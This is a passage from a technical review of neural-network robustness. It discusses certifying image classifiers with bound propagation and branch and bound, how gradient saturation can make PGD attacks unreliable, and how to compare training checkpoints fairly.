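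Verifying these networks now takes a lot of computing time. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds, and these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. They also led to a new competition benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, which has ten problems from each network. About 30% of the benchmark's problems timed out in this test, compared with 5% of the original tasks, so results on the benchmark will understate how well verifiers do on a whole test set.

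Nearly half of the timeouts come from the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and fewer than a tenth come from the two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Those two networks, however, have certified fractions of about 35% and ordinary accuracy below 58%. At the same limit, Wang and colleagues' largest adversarially trained network had an ordinary accuracy of 93.25% and withstood AutoAttack on 70.69% of test images, but withstanding those attacks does not prove that the network is robust on any of the images.

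## The view that lightly trained networks can be certified by bound propagation alone

Certified training makes proofs easier but greatly reduces accuracy. According to the fourth view, stopping ordinary training early could also make proofs easier, with a smaller loss of accuracy. After a few epochs the weights are still small, so the bounds that a verifier propagates through the layers might stay narrow enough to prove many points robust without branch and bound. A proof would then take milliseconds instead of minutes.

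### Why smaller weights might help

Smaller weights keep IBP's intervals narrower and can also leave fewer unstable neurons. A first-layer neuron with weights w and offset b has input h = w · x + b at the unperturbed image x. Changing each pixel by up to ε moves this input by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the neuron is stable whenever |h| > ε‖w‖₁. For example, if h = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a neuron with ‖w‖₁ = 4 is stable because its input can move by only 0.4, but with ‖w‖₁ = 8 the input can move by 0.8 and the neuron is unstable. CROWN represents stable neurons exactly, so fewer unstable neurons mean a tighter bound.

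Both effects lower the verifier's upper bound on how far the margin can fall inside the ε-ball. The verifier certifies a point when the margin at the unperturbed image exceeds that bound.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose that a network's margin near some image is

c − ReLU(k(a + b)) − ReLU(k(a − b))

where a and b are the changes to two pixels, each between −ε and ε. The margin at the unperturbed image is c, and k is the size of the weights. The verifier needs to know how far the margin can drop below c.

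The true maximum drop in the margin is 2kε. If both neurons are on, the drop is k(a + b) + k(a − b) = 2ka, which is at most 2kε. If only one is on, the drop is k(a + b) or k(a − b), and neither can exceed 2kε. If both are off, the margin doesn't drop.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound of 4kε. Each neuron's input lies between −2kε and 2kε, so each output can be as large as 2kε, and IBP adds the two maxima. Both neurons could reach their maximum together only if a were 2ε, which is outside the ball.

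CROWN gives an upper bound of 3kε. Its upper line for a neuron with input y between −2kε and 2kε is (y + 2kε)/2. Adding the lines for both neurons cancels b and leaves ka + 2kε, which is at most 3kε. Adjusting the slopes of the lower lines, as α-CROWN does, would not tighten this bound, because it uses only the upper lines.

The next example uses four checkpoints and ε = 0.1. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

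| k | c | True lowest margin | CROWN's bound | IBP's bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | IBP certifies the point |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | CROWN certifies it, IBP doesn't |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Only branch and bound certifies it |
| 6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | An attack succeeds |

At k = 4, the verifier has to split both neurons. If the first neuron is off, CROWN limits the drop to 0.8, leaving a margin of at least 0.2. If it is on, the limit is still 1.2, so the verifier splits the second neuron too. The drop is then at most 0.8 whether the second neuron is on or off, which completes the proof. At k = 6, setting a = 0.1 and b = 0 makes each neuron output 0.6, and the margin falls to −0.1.

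The fourth view predicts this pattern. The margin at the unperturbed image more than doubles over the four checkpoints, but the image goes from easy to certify, to hard to certify, to vulnerable.

### Only the ratio matters

This pattern depends only on the ratio c/k, not on the overall size of the weights. Multiplying c and k by the same positive number multiplies the margin and all three bounds by that number, so none of them changes sign. IBP certifies the point when c/k is above 4ε, CROWN when it is above 3ε, and branch and bound when it is above 2ε. At the four checkpoints, c/k is 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 and about 0.18. A checkpoint with k = 6 and c = 3 would have weights as large as the vulnerable one, but IBP would certify it as easily as the first because its c/k is also 0.5.

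Larger networks behave in the same way. Halving every weight in a six-layer ReLU network without offsets divides both the width of the final interval and every margin by 2⁶, or 64. Doubling a neuron's weights and offset doubles both |h| and ε‖w‖₁, so a stable neuron remains stable.

Early checkpoints are easier to certify only if the bounds on the drop grow faster than the margins as training continues. The first view relies on a similar condition, that gradients grow faster than margins. But a verifier's bounds can also become looser or tighter while the true drop stays the same. In the example, IBP's bound is always twice the true drop, but this ratio may not stay constant in a real network.

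### Bounds are loose before training starts

If training were what loosened the bounds, they should be tight at the beginning. They are not. Shi and colleagues calculated how much wider IBP's intervals become from one layer to the next in an untrained network. With n inputs per neuron, the average width grows by a factor of

(n/2) × the average absolute weight

With Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing the starting weights, this factor is √n/4. A convolutional neuron that takes a 3 × 3 patch of 64 channels has 576 inputs, so the factor is 6, and five such layers widen the intervals 7,776-fold. A single fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs widens them about 45-fold.

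Wide intervals are a problem only if the true range of outputs is much narrower. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference with a ratio called tightness, the width of the smallest box containing all the true outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means its bounds are almost useless.

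They first analysed networks without ReLUs, where both widths have simple formulas. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true radius is |W₂W₁|ε and IBP's radius is |W₂||W₁|ε (here ε stands for a vector with ε in every entry). Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products, where d is the number of hidden neurons. In an untrained network, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum grows like √d. IBP adds the products' absolute values, so its sum grows like d. Tightness is therefore about 1.25/√d for large d.

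With 500 hidden neurons, tightness is 0.056, so IBP's box is about 18 times too wide. Adding a ReLU raises tightness by a factor of only about √2. Adding layers lowers it much further. For six layers without ReLUs, each 500 neurons wide, the result of Mao and colleagues limits tightness to at most 0.056³, which is less than 0.0002.

These formulas don't depend on the size of the starting weights. Shi and colleagues chose smaller starting weights so that the average interval width stays constant from layer to layer. But Mao and colleagues point out that this can't improve tightness, because the true range shrinks too.

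Tightness was also low at the end of training unless the training objective included IBP. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 in a network adversarially trained at 2/255 and 0.007 in one trained at 8/255. With IBP training, the figures were 0.803 and 0.977. In another experiment, lowering the perturbation limit for adversarial training from 0.05 to as little as 0.00001 hardly affected tightness. The smallest limit is about 1/400 of a brightness step, so training with it is almost the same as ordinary training.

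IBP therefore seems very loose at the start and end of ordinary training. It could be tighter somewhere in between, but these experiments give no reason to expect that. They provide weaker evidence about CROWN, because it keeps many of the cancellations that IBP loses.

### Unstable neurons and the cost of a proof

When bound propagation fails, the time branch and bound takes depends largely on the number of unstable neurons, but also on how many wrong classes have not yet been ruled out. Tjeng and colleagues verified a certified MNIST network in 3.5 seconds per image, and quick bounds had ruled out an average of 6.57 of the nine wrong classes before the solver started.

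Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tested how much smaller weights help. They used adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.1, then added a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and then also set the smallest remaining weights to zero.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Mean time per image |
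|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| With the penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| With the penalty and small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |

The time limit per image was an hour for the first network and two minutes for the others, and Xiao and colleagues tested the first on only 100 images. Even so, the difference is very large, and accuracy hardly changed.

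This is good evidence that small and sparse weights make proofs easier. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to sparsity, because zero weights leave the solver with fewer variables. The penalty pushes many weights to zero while the network still has to classify correctly, but stopping early leaves weights close to their random starting values, and few of those are zero.

They then added a second penalty, which targets unstable neurons directly. For a neuron with input bounds l and u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + u · l), which is low when the bounds have the same sign and high when they have opposite signs. Adding this penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

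Which neurons count as unstable depends partly on the bounding method. In the third layer of one set of MNIST networks, plain interval bounds overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%, and an improved version overestimated it by up to 36.8%. A verifier using these bounds therefore treats some neurons as unstable even though they never switch inside the ball. A neuron that is unstable over the whole ball can also be stable in part of it. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses this during branch and bound, where splitting one neuron can make others stable, so that they don't need to be split.

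A high proportion of stable neurons isn't always enough for certification. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to keep their neurons in the same state when the input changes slightly. In their largest MNIST network at ε = 0.3, 52.5% of neurons were stable and accuracy under PGD was 91.9%, but α,β-CROWN certified no images when given two minutes per image. The network has about 48,000 ReLUs, so more than 20,000 were still unstable.

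Robustness to attack doesn't guarantee that a network can be certified either. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a comparison of training methods, describes an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstood AutoAttack on 98.97% of test images at ε = 0.1. The verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. So even if early checkpoints were more robust than later ones, they wouldn't necessarily be easier to certify.

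### Late training might reduce the number of unstable neurons

On the second view, very long training could make verification easier. If region borders move away from the data late in training, as Humayun and colleagues observed, fewer neurons should switch near a typical image, and fewer should be unstable.

This is only an inference, because local complexity is estimated from a few points very close to the image and doesn't establish anything about the much larger ε-ball. A verifier also has to prove that a neuron is stable, which becomes harder if growing weights widen the neuron's bounds. Patel and Montúfar found that Lipschitz constants could rise while local complexity fell, so the two effects may work against each other.

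The same observations offer the fourth view some support, because local complexity usually also fell near the start of training. If the number of unstable neurons follows the same curve, it would be low early in training, peak around the time the network fits its training data, and be low again very late. An early checkpoint would then have fewer unstable neurons than a moderately late one, but might not have fewer than a very late one.

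### Ordinary networks that bound propagation can certify

Bound propagation alone can certify a large share of test images on some ordinarily trained networks. The best evidence comes from Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. Their verifier, GPUPoly, computes bounds as precise as CROWN's without splitting. They ran it on 10,000 test images for each of three such networks and compared it with CROWN-IBP, whose bounds are looser.

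| Network | ε | Correctly classified | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by GPUPoly | Median time for GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 8/255 | 98.44% | 0% | 72.91% | 9 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 8/255 | 99.01% | 0% | 88.85% | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.5/255 | 56.07% | 0% | 45.19% | 8 ms |

The convolutional network has about 88,000 neurons, so bound propagation can work on ordinary networks of a fair size. But it worked only with the more precise bounds, and the perturbation limits were small for these datasets. For MNIST, 8/255 is about a tenth of the common limit of 0.3.

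These results support only half of the fourth view. They show that ordinary training can produce networks that can be certified without branch and bound, but Müller and colleagues didn't compare training lengths. Nothing suggests that light training made the networks easy to certify.

### Ordinary networks that verifiers can't certify

Other ordinarily trained networks give almost no certificates, even with branch and bound. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with 100 hidden neurons on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and on a set of traffic signs. Marabou, a verifier that can split neurons into cases, had a success rate between 0% and 1.5% on their accurate networks with no robustness training.

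That range covers several definitions of robustness. Under the usual definition, which requires the label to stay correct throughout the ball, Marabou certified 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the traffic signs. Under a stricter definition, which limits how far the outputs can move, it certified 0.5% and 0%. Because the networks are so small, most of the failures to certify probably reflect real adversarial examples rather than loose bounds.

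Liu and colleagues also tested three ordinarily trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using α,β-CROWN with three minutes for each of 200 images.

| Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Stable neurons | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 million | 77.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.34 million | 80.6% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 million | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The certified fractions were low mainly because the networks misclassified images or the verifier found adversarial examples. Tighter bounds could not have certified those images. Almost every neuron was also unstable, but the average verification times imply that the verifier ran out of time on at most 37% of the images for any of these networks.

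The paper's standard training length is 400 epochs. Without an early checkpoint for comparison, these results can't show whether training the networks for that long made them harder to certify. The networks could have been just as hard to certify after five epochs.

### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Certified robustness can vary greatly between training runs even when accuracy is the same. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Each run stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, allowing five minutes per image.

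| ε | Mean certified fraction | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. The choice of test images doesn't explain the spread in certified fractions. When Le and Cao divided the 100 images into two halves, the networks' certified fractions on one half correlated with those on the other at 0.966 or higher.

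Certified fractions for one lightly trained network and one long-trained network from different seeds could therefore differ by 30 points for reasons unrelated to training length. The results are also very sensitive to ε. Raising it from 0.006 to 0.008 cut the mean certified fraction by almost three quarters.

Training length may account for part of the spread. Each run stopped at a fixed accuracy rather than a fixed epoch, so some networks probably trained longer than others. If Le and Cao published the stopping epochs alongside the certified fractions, anyone could check whether the networks that stopped sooner were easier to certify.

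### Missing measurements between the start and end of training

No published study seems to have certified successive checkpoints of an ordinary training run. The simpler question of how a network's sensitivity changes during training is also an open problem, according to a recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

The closest match to the fourth view is an experiment in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), which used ordinary MNIST networks trained for only ten epochs. It included 16 networks of each of three architectures, with average accuracies between 97.04% and 98.63%. The paper found that bounds tighter than CROWN's performed well across architectures and perturbation limits. However, the experiment was designed to compare verifiers, and every network trained for the same ten epochs, so it shows that bound propagation can be applied to lightly trained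 networks but not that light training helps.

Webb and colleagues came closer to following a single training run, but they tried to certify the network only after 100 epochs of ordinary training, not after one or ten.

Khromov and Singh's measurements cover ordinary training from the start. Their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is a product over the layers, so it works like a crude form of bound propagation. Dividing it by their lower bound gives a rough measure of how loose it is. Over the whole run, this ratio rose by only about 5% in the network with 256 hidden neurons and fell to about a quarter of its starting value in the network with 65,536.

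In these two networks, training greatly increased sensitivity without making the crude bound much looser relative to it. If the same is true of IBP and CROWN, an early checkpoint would be easier to certify only at points where its margins are larger relative to its sensitivity, and it would also be more robust at those points. But both networks have a single hidden layer, and looseness may change differently in deep networks. For ResNet50, the upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training.

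A verifier can't certify an image that the network misclassifies, which rules out most images at very early checkpoints. An untrained network with ten classes gets only about 10% of images right, so the certified fraction starts at about 10% or less. It can reach a high level only after the network has learned to classify most images, so any early peak has to come after most of the rise in ordinary accuracy.

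## Why attacks on long-trained networks give conflicting results

Simon-Gabriel et al. found that their CIFAR-10 networks became more vulnerable to attacks late in training, while Humayun et al. and Fahradyan et al. found that theirs became less vulnerable. Either attacks miss more of the adversarial examples that exist for long-trained networks, or the experiments differ in some setting that reverses the effect of long training.

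Attack failure could explain only the second finding, because it makes a network look safer than it is.

### How a confident network loses its gradients

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class y. The probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes, where z_k is the logit of class k. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

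∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_j∇z_j

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Following the first part, the true-class term, lowers the correct logit. Following the other terms raises the wrong ones.

Long training tends to enlarge the logits, which pushes p_y towards 1 and every p_j towards 0. In a two-class network with a large margin m, both 1 − p_y and p_j are about e^(−m), so the whole gradient shrinks exponentially as m grows. A smaller gradient doesn't by itself weaken PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. The attack goes wrong when the computer rounds parts of the gradient to zero, which happens at two different margins.

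The true-class term reaches zero first. To avoid overflow, standard software computes p_y as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. A 32-bit number holds 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything below 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once m exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6, e^(−m) falls below 2⁻²⁴, so p_y is exactly 1 and the true-class term is exactly zero. With ten classes, up to nine small numbers add together, so the margin may reach 16.6 + ln 9, or about 18.8, before this happens. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls the effect softmax collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the same threshold of 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers.

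The wrong-class terms stay nonzero longer because the software never adds them to 1. The smallest positive 32-bit number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. A term therefore becomes zero when m exceeds 150 × ln 2, or about 104. Some systems save time by treating everything below 2⁻¹²⁶ as zero, which lowers the limit to about 87.

Between the two thresholds, the gradient is nonzero but can point the wrong way. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the correct logit three times as fast as the wrong one. Brightening then widens the margin, so an attacker should darken the pixel. But without the true-class term, the gradient reflects only the rise in the wrong logit, so PGD brightens the pixel.

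The same rounding can disturb training. Barron and colleagues trained a small network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. When its margins reached the first threshold, at about step 1,250, the loss spiked and test accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. With a corrected loss function, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also attributes such spikes to limited numerical precision. A checkpoint saved during a spike could be unrepresentative of the rest of the run.

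### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Researchers first saw this problem in a defence called distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a number T and then removes the division. This makes the logits T times larger, and the gradients round to zero. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that dividing the logits by T again restores the gradients. The defence had not made the network any safer, because this division doesn't change the labels it predicts.

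Ordinary training can have the same effect. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers without defences to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They attacked some of them with PGD at ε = 0.031 and counted how often every pixel's gradient was exactly zero. For a 20-layer residual network trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, every gradient was zero at the first step on all 1,000 clear test images.

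They also worked through two images by hand. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. The other had a gap of 36.6 and a nonzero gradient. This fits the arithmetic above if the system treated the tiniest numbers as zero. At a gap of 36.6, the true-class term should already be zero, but the wrong-class term is still nonzero.

Mahmood and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The table gives the residual network's accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

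| Training data | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

Changing the attack's loss removed all the apparent robustness of the network trained on both kinds of mark. On the other network, the two losses gave matching results for perturbations up to 8/255, even though its gradients were zero on every image. Zero gradients therefore make an attack result unreliable, but not necessarily wrong.

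The study shows that ordinary training can cause gradient saturation, but not how many epochs that takes on CIFAR-10. It doesn't compare checkpoints, and its task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident.

### Attack losses that ignore the scale of the logits

The margin loss avoids saturation because its gradient contains no probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies this gradient by ten and leaves its signs alone. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, goes further and keeps the loss itself unchanged:

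DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Logits of 30, 10 and 5, with the first class correct, give −20/25 = −0.8. Logits of 3, 1 and 0.5 give the same value. The formula needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator.

Another remedy is to keep cross-entropy but first rescale the logits so that the gap between the top two equals a fixed number t. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, choose t to minimise the worst rounding error relative to the gradient. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + eᵗ), which gives t ≈ 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, which achieves 97% of that maximum. Yu and colleagues report that their loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and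 CIFAR-100.

### Recognising masked gradients

Gradient saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The ballot results show two of the standard signs of masking. Accuracy under attack rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as ε grew, which is impossible for a perfect attack because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. Accuracy also stayed well above zero at ε = 255/255, which places no limit on the perturbation.

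Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used two further tests. They plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image and found it full of spikes, where a gradient search gets stuck. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to trust.

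An evaluator can also try an attack that doesn't follow gradients. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes one for ReLU networks. Accuracy under this attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD and other leading attacks.

### How much AutoAttack settles

AutoAttack consists of four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square, changes random patches without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that the late rise in robustness can't come from gradient masking, because it also appears under AutoAttack. In one experiment by Humayun and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack also rose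 late in training.

DLR and Square work however confident the network is, so using them largely addresses the worry about large logits. The worry is also weaker for the MNIST network, which Fahradyan and colleagues trained with squared error, following Humayun and colleagues. Squared error pulls the outputs towards fixed targets, usually 0 and 1, so more training doesn't keep enlarging the logits.

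It is weaker evidence against other kinds of masking. Fahradyan and colleagues gave the gradient-based attacks 10 steps instead of the usual 100, and Square 2,000 queries instead of the usual 5,000. Region migration might itself cause such short attacks to miss adversarial examples, since it leaves the network's output nearly flat around the image.

AutoAttack can be badly wrong. The defence that Zhang and colleagues examined kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plain PGD with 500 steps cut this to 54.0%, and attacks designed for the defence cut it to about 11%. Most of that gap came from random noise and an unusual way of combining layers, which ordinary networks don't have, so an error this large is unlikely for a plain ResNet18. (The first version of their report had the opposite problem. A bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the limit, and the defence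 looked weaker than it was.)

Proving that robustness rose between two checkpoints requires certificates as well as attacks, even if AutoAttack runs perfectly. The certified share of the test set at the later checkpoint must exceed the accuracy under attack at the earlier one. For example, if accuracy under attack rose from 20% to 60%, certifying just over 20% of the test set at the later checkpoint would be enough.

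This looks feasible on MNIST, where the late rise appeared at ε = 0.03. Müller and colleagues certified most test images at almost the same limit for an ordinary fully connected network, although a network trained for very long may have looser bounds.

### How the experiments differ

If saturation doesn't account for the late rise, the explanation may lie in the settings.

| Study and data | Vulnerability late in training | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Training images | Batch size | ε | Attack |
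|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Rises | Yes | Not given | 50,000 | Not given | 0.0008 | PGD |
| Humayun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Falls | No | 0 | 50,000 | 64 to 512 | 0.03 to 0.20 | PGD, 10 steps |
| Humayun and colleagues, MNIST | Falls | No | 0.01 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.03 to 0.20 | PGD, 100 steps |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Falls | No | 0 | 50,000 | 256 | 0.0025 | AutoAttack, 10 steps |
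| Fahradyan and colleagues, MNIST | Falls | No | 0.01 | Not given | 256 | 0.03 | AutoAttack, 10 steps |

The amount of data can't explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10, because all three groups used the same training set. It may affect when the late rise happens, since training on more MNIST images made it happen earlier.

Different perturbation limits do not explain all of the conflict, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and Fahradyan and colleagues tested comparable attacks and got opposite results. The smallest limit Humayun and colleagues used is almost 40 times the one Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, but Fahradyan and colleagues saw vulnerability fall at 0.0025, only about three times the limit at which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw it rise. Image size also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked training on images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, where they expect gradient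 norms to be about eight times larger. Their limit of 0.0008 therefore does roughly as much damage as 0.0064 would on an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, which is more than Fahradyan and colleagues allowed.

The number of attack steps probably matters little at limits as small as 0.0008, where the network is close to affine. It could matter more for Humayun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. Their step size of 0.0156 is about half the 0.03 limit, so each step is coarse, and the attack has only ten steps to refine the perturbation. A longer attack with finer steps might find more adversarial examples at the late checkpoints. On MNIST, though, the late rise still appeared with a 100-step attack.

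The effect of weight decay is harder to separate from attack failure, because weight decay also limits the margins. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. The gradients shrink like e^(−m) as the margin m grows. Once they fall below that constant, the updates shrink too, and weight decay can balance them. Barron and colleagues calculate that margins then stop growing near ln(10⁸), or about 18.4. Their experiments on modular arithmetic matched this, and the margins kept rising without weight decay. The CIFAR-10 runs that showed delayed robustness used Adam without weight decay, so their margins were not limited in this way. A network trained with weight decay could look less robust only because a cross-entropy attack works better on it.

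### Could both trends belong to one curve?

Vulnerability might rise for a while and then fall as training continues, and each group may have measured a different part of that curve. Dong and colleagues found this pattern when they adversarially trained a large network for a very long time.

In the experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, vulnerability began to rise around epoch 40 to 50. In the ResNet18 that Humayun and colleagues trained, it began to fall after about 10,000 steps. Comparing them requires converting epochs to steps. On CIFAR-10, the number of steps in an epoch is 50,000 divided by the batch size.

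| Batch size | Epochs 40 to 50, in steps | 10,000 steps, in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31,000 to 39,000 | 13 |
| 128 | 16,000 to 20,000 | 26 |
| 256 | 7,800 to 9,800 | 51 |
| 512 | 3,900 to 4,900 | 102 |

A single curve can fit both results only if the rise in vulnerability comes before the fall. The rise did come first if Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batches of 256 or more. If they used batches of 128 or fewer, their networks only started to become more vulnerable thousands of steps after the ResNet18 had started to become more robust. Comparing networks by steps is also imperfect, because the learning rate, depth and width all affect how far a network changes in one step.

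The single-curve idea fits the citation graphs better. Ennadir and colleagues trained for 300 epochs. If each epoch was a single update on the whole graph, as is common for graphs this small, their runs ended after 300 steps, long before delayed robustness would be likely to appear. But no one has taken a run in which vulnerability rose and continued it to 200,000 steps, so the idea remains untested.

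### Batch normalisation

The CIFAR-10 networks that became more vulnerable had batch normalisation after every convolution, and the networks that became more robust did not. Humayun and colleagues varied batch size, weight decay and batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and they report that only adding batch normalisation removed or greatly delayed the late rise in accuracy under attack. Batch normalisation is therefore the best-supported explanation for why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw no late improvement.

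Losing a late improvement doesn't explain why their networks got worse. That would have left vulnerability unchanged, but it rose along with the test loss. Training the same networks without batch normalisation would show whether batch normalisation also causes the rise, but neither side has published that experiment.

Papyan and colleagues' networks included ResNets, which normally use batch normalisation, and robustness to DeepFool still improved late in training, though the median gain was small. Batch normalisation may therefore delay or weaken late robustness without always preventing it.

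## What makes a comparison between training stages fair

Anyone repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments with and without batch normalisation would still have to choose which checkpoints to compare, which test points to count, how many runs to train and which ε to use, and any of these choices can reverse the result.

### Equal epochs, equal accuracy or equal compute

One rule is to choose the epochs in advance, such as 5 and 200, and use them in every run. The experimenter then can't pick checkpoints to suit a conclusion, and the comparison measures how a network changes as training continues, which is the most direct question.

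The same number of epochs can mean different amounts of training in different set-ups. An epoch contains fewer weight updates when the batches are larger. The learning rate schedule also matters. If the learning rate falls gradually to zero over 200 epochs, the steps are still large at epoch 50, whereas a run planned to last 50 epochs would have ended with small ones. Comparing two checkpoints from one long run therefore shows the effect of stopping that run early, which may differ from the effect of planning a short one.

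Papers on certified training have often compared a new method with published results that used different schedules, verifiers and time limits, which has distorted the comparisons. In earlier results on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer methods certified 93.62% of test images and plain IBP certified 93.10%. When Mao and colleagues gave every method the same 70 epochs, the same verifier and careful tuning, the figures rose to 93.95% and 93.80%, and the lead shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points.

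A second rule is to compare checkpoints with equal test accuracy, because stability means little without accuracy. A network that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer, so no attack can succeed, and a verifier can certify every image that the network classifies correctly. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% of the test set at any ε. A very early checkpoint may likewise be stable partly because its output depends on little of the image.

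Equal accuracy is easy to arrange late in training because test accuracy has levelled off, so two checkpoints can be equally accurate even if one has trained for a hundred times as many epochs. Lightly trained models are much harder to match. A checkpoint from epoch 3 usually can't reach the accuracy of one from epoch 200 unless the experimenter also changes the network's size or learning rate, and that change could itself explain a difference in robustness.

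Accuracy is also a result of training, so holding it equal can remove part of the effect under study. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, similarly warns about adjusting a comparison of two models for a statistic such as early validation loss. The models may differ in that statistic because they train differently.

The third rule, equal compute, suits someone with a fixed amount of compute. One 200-epoch run uses as much as forty 5-epoch runs, or as a short run of a much larger network. Runs with equal epochs can also use very different amounts of compute if their training objectives differ. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation per epoch as ordinary training, because it computes a gradient for each attack step as well as for the weight update. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that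 IBP training takes twice as long as ordinary training.

The budget should include verification. If CROWN can certify a lightly trained model in milliseconds per image, that model might be the better choice even if branch and bound could eventually certify more images for a long-trained one. But the result depends on hardware and software, and it shows more about what a given budget can achieve than about how training changes a network.

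The best main comparison for studying how training length affects robustness is between fixed checkpoints within each run, with test accuracy reported beside every result. Comparing pairs of late checkpoints with equal accuracy is a useful check.

### Which points to count

Suppose an experimenter tests an early and a late checkpoint on the same 1,000 points, with these results:

| | Early | Late |
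|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 900 | 980 |
| Certified | 450 | 470 |
| Attacked | 270 | 400 |
| Undecided | 180 | 110 |
| Certified, as a share of all points | 45% | 47% |
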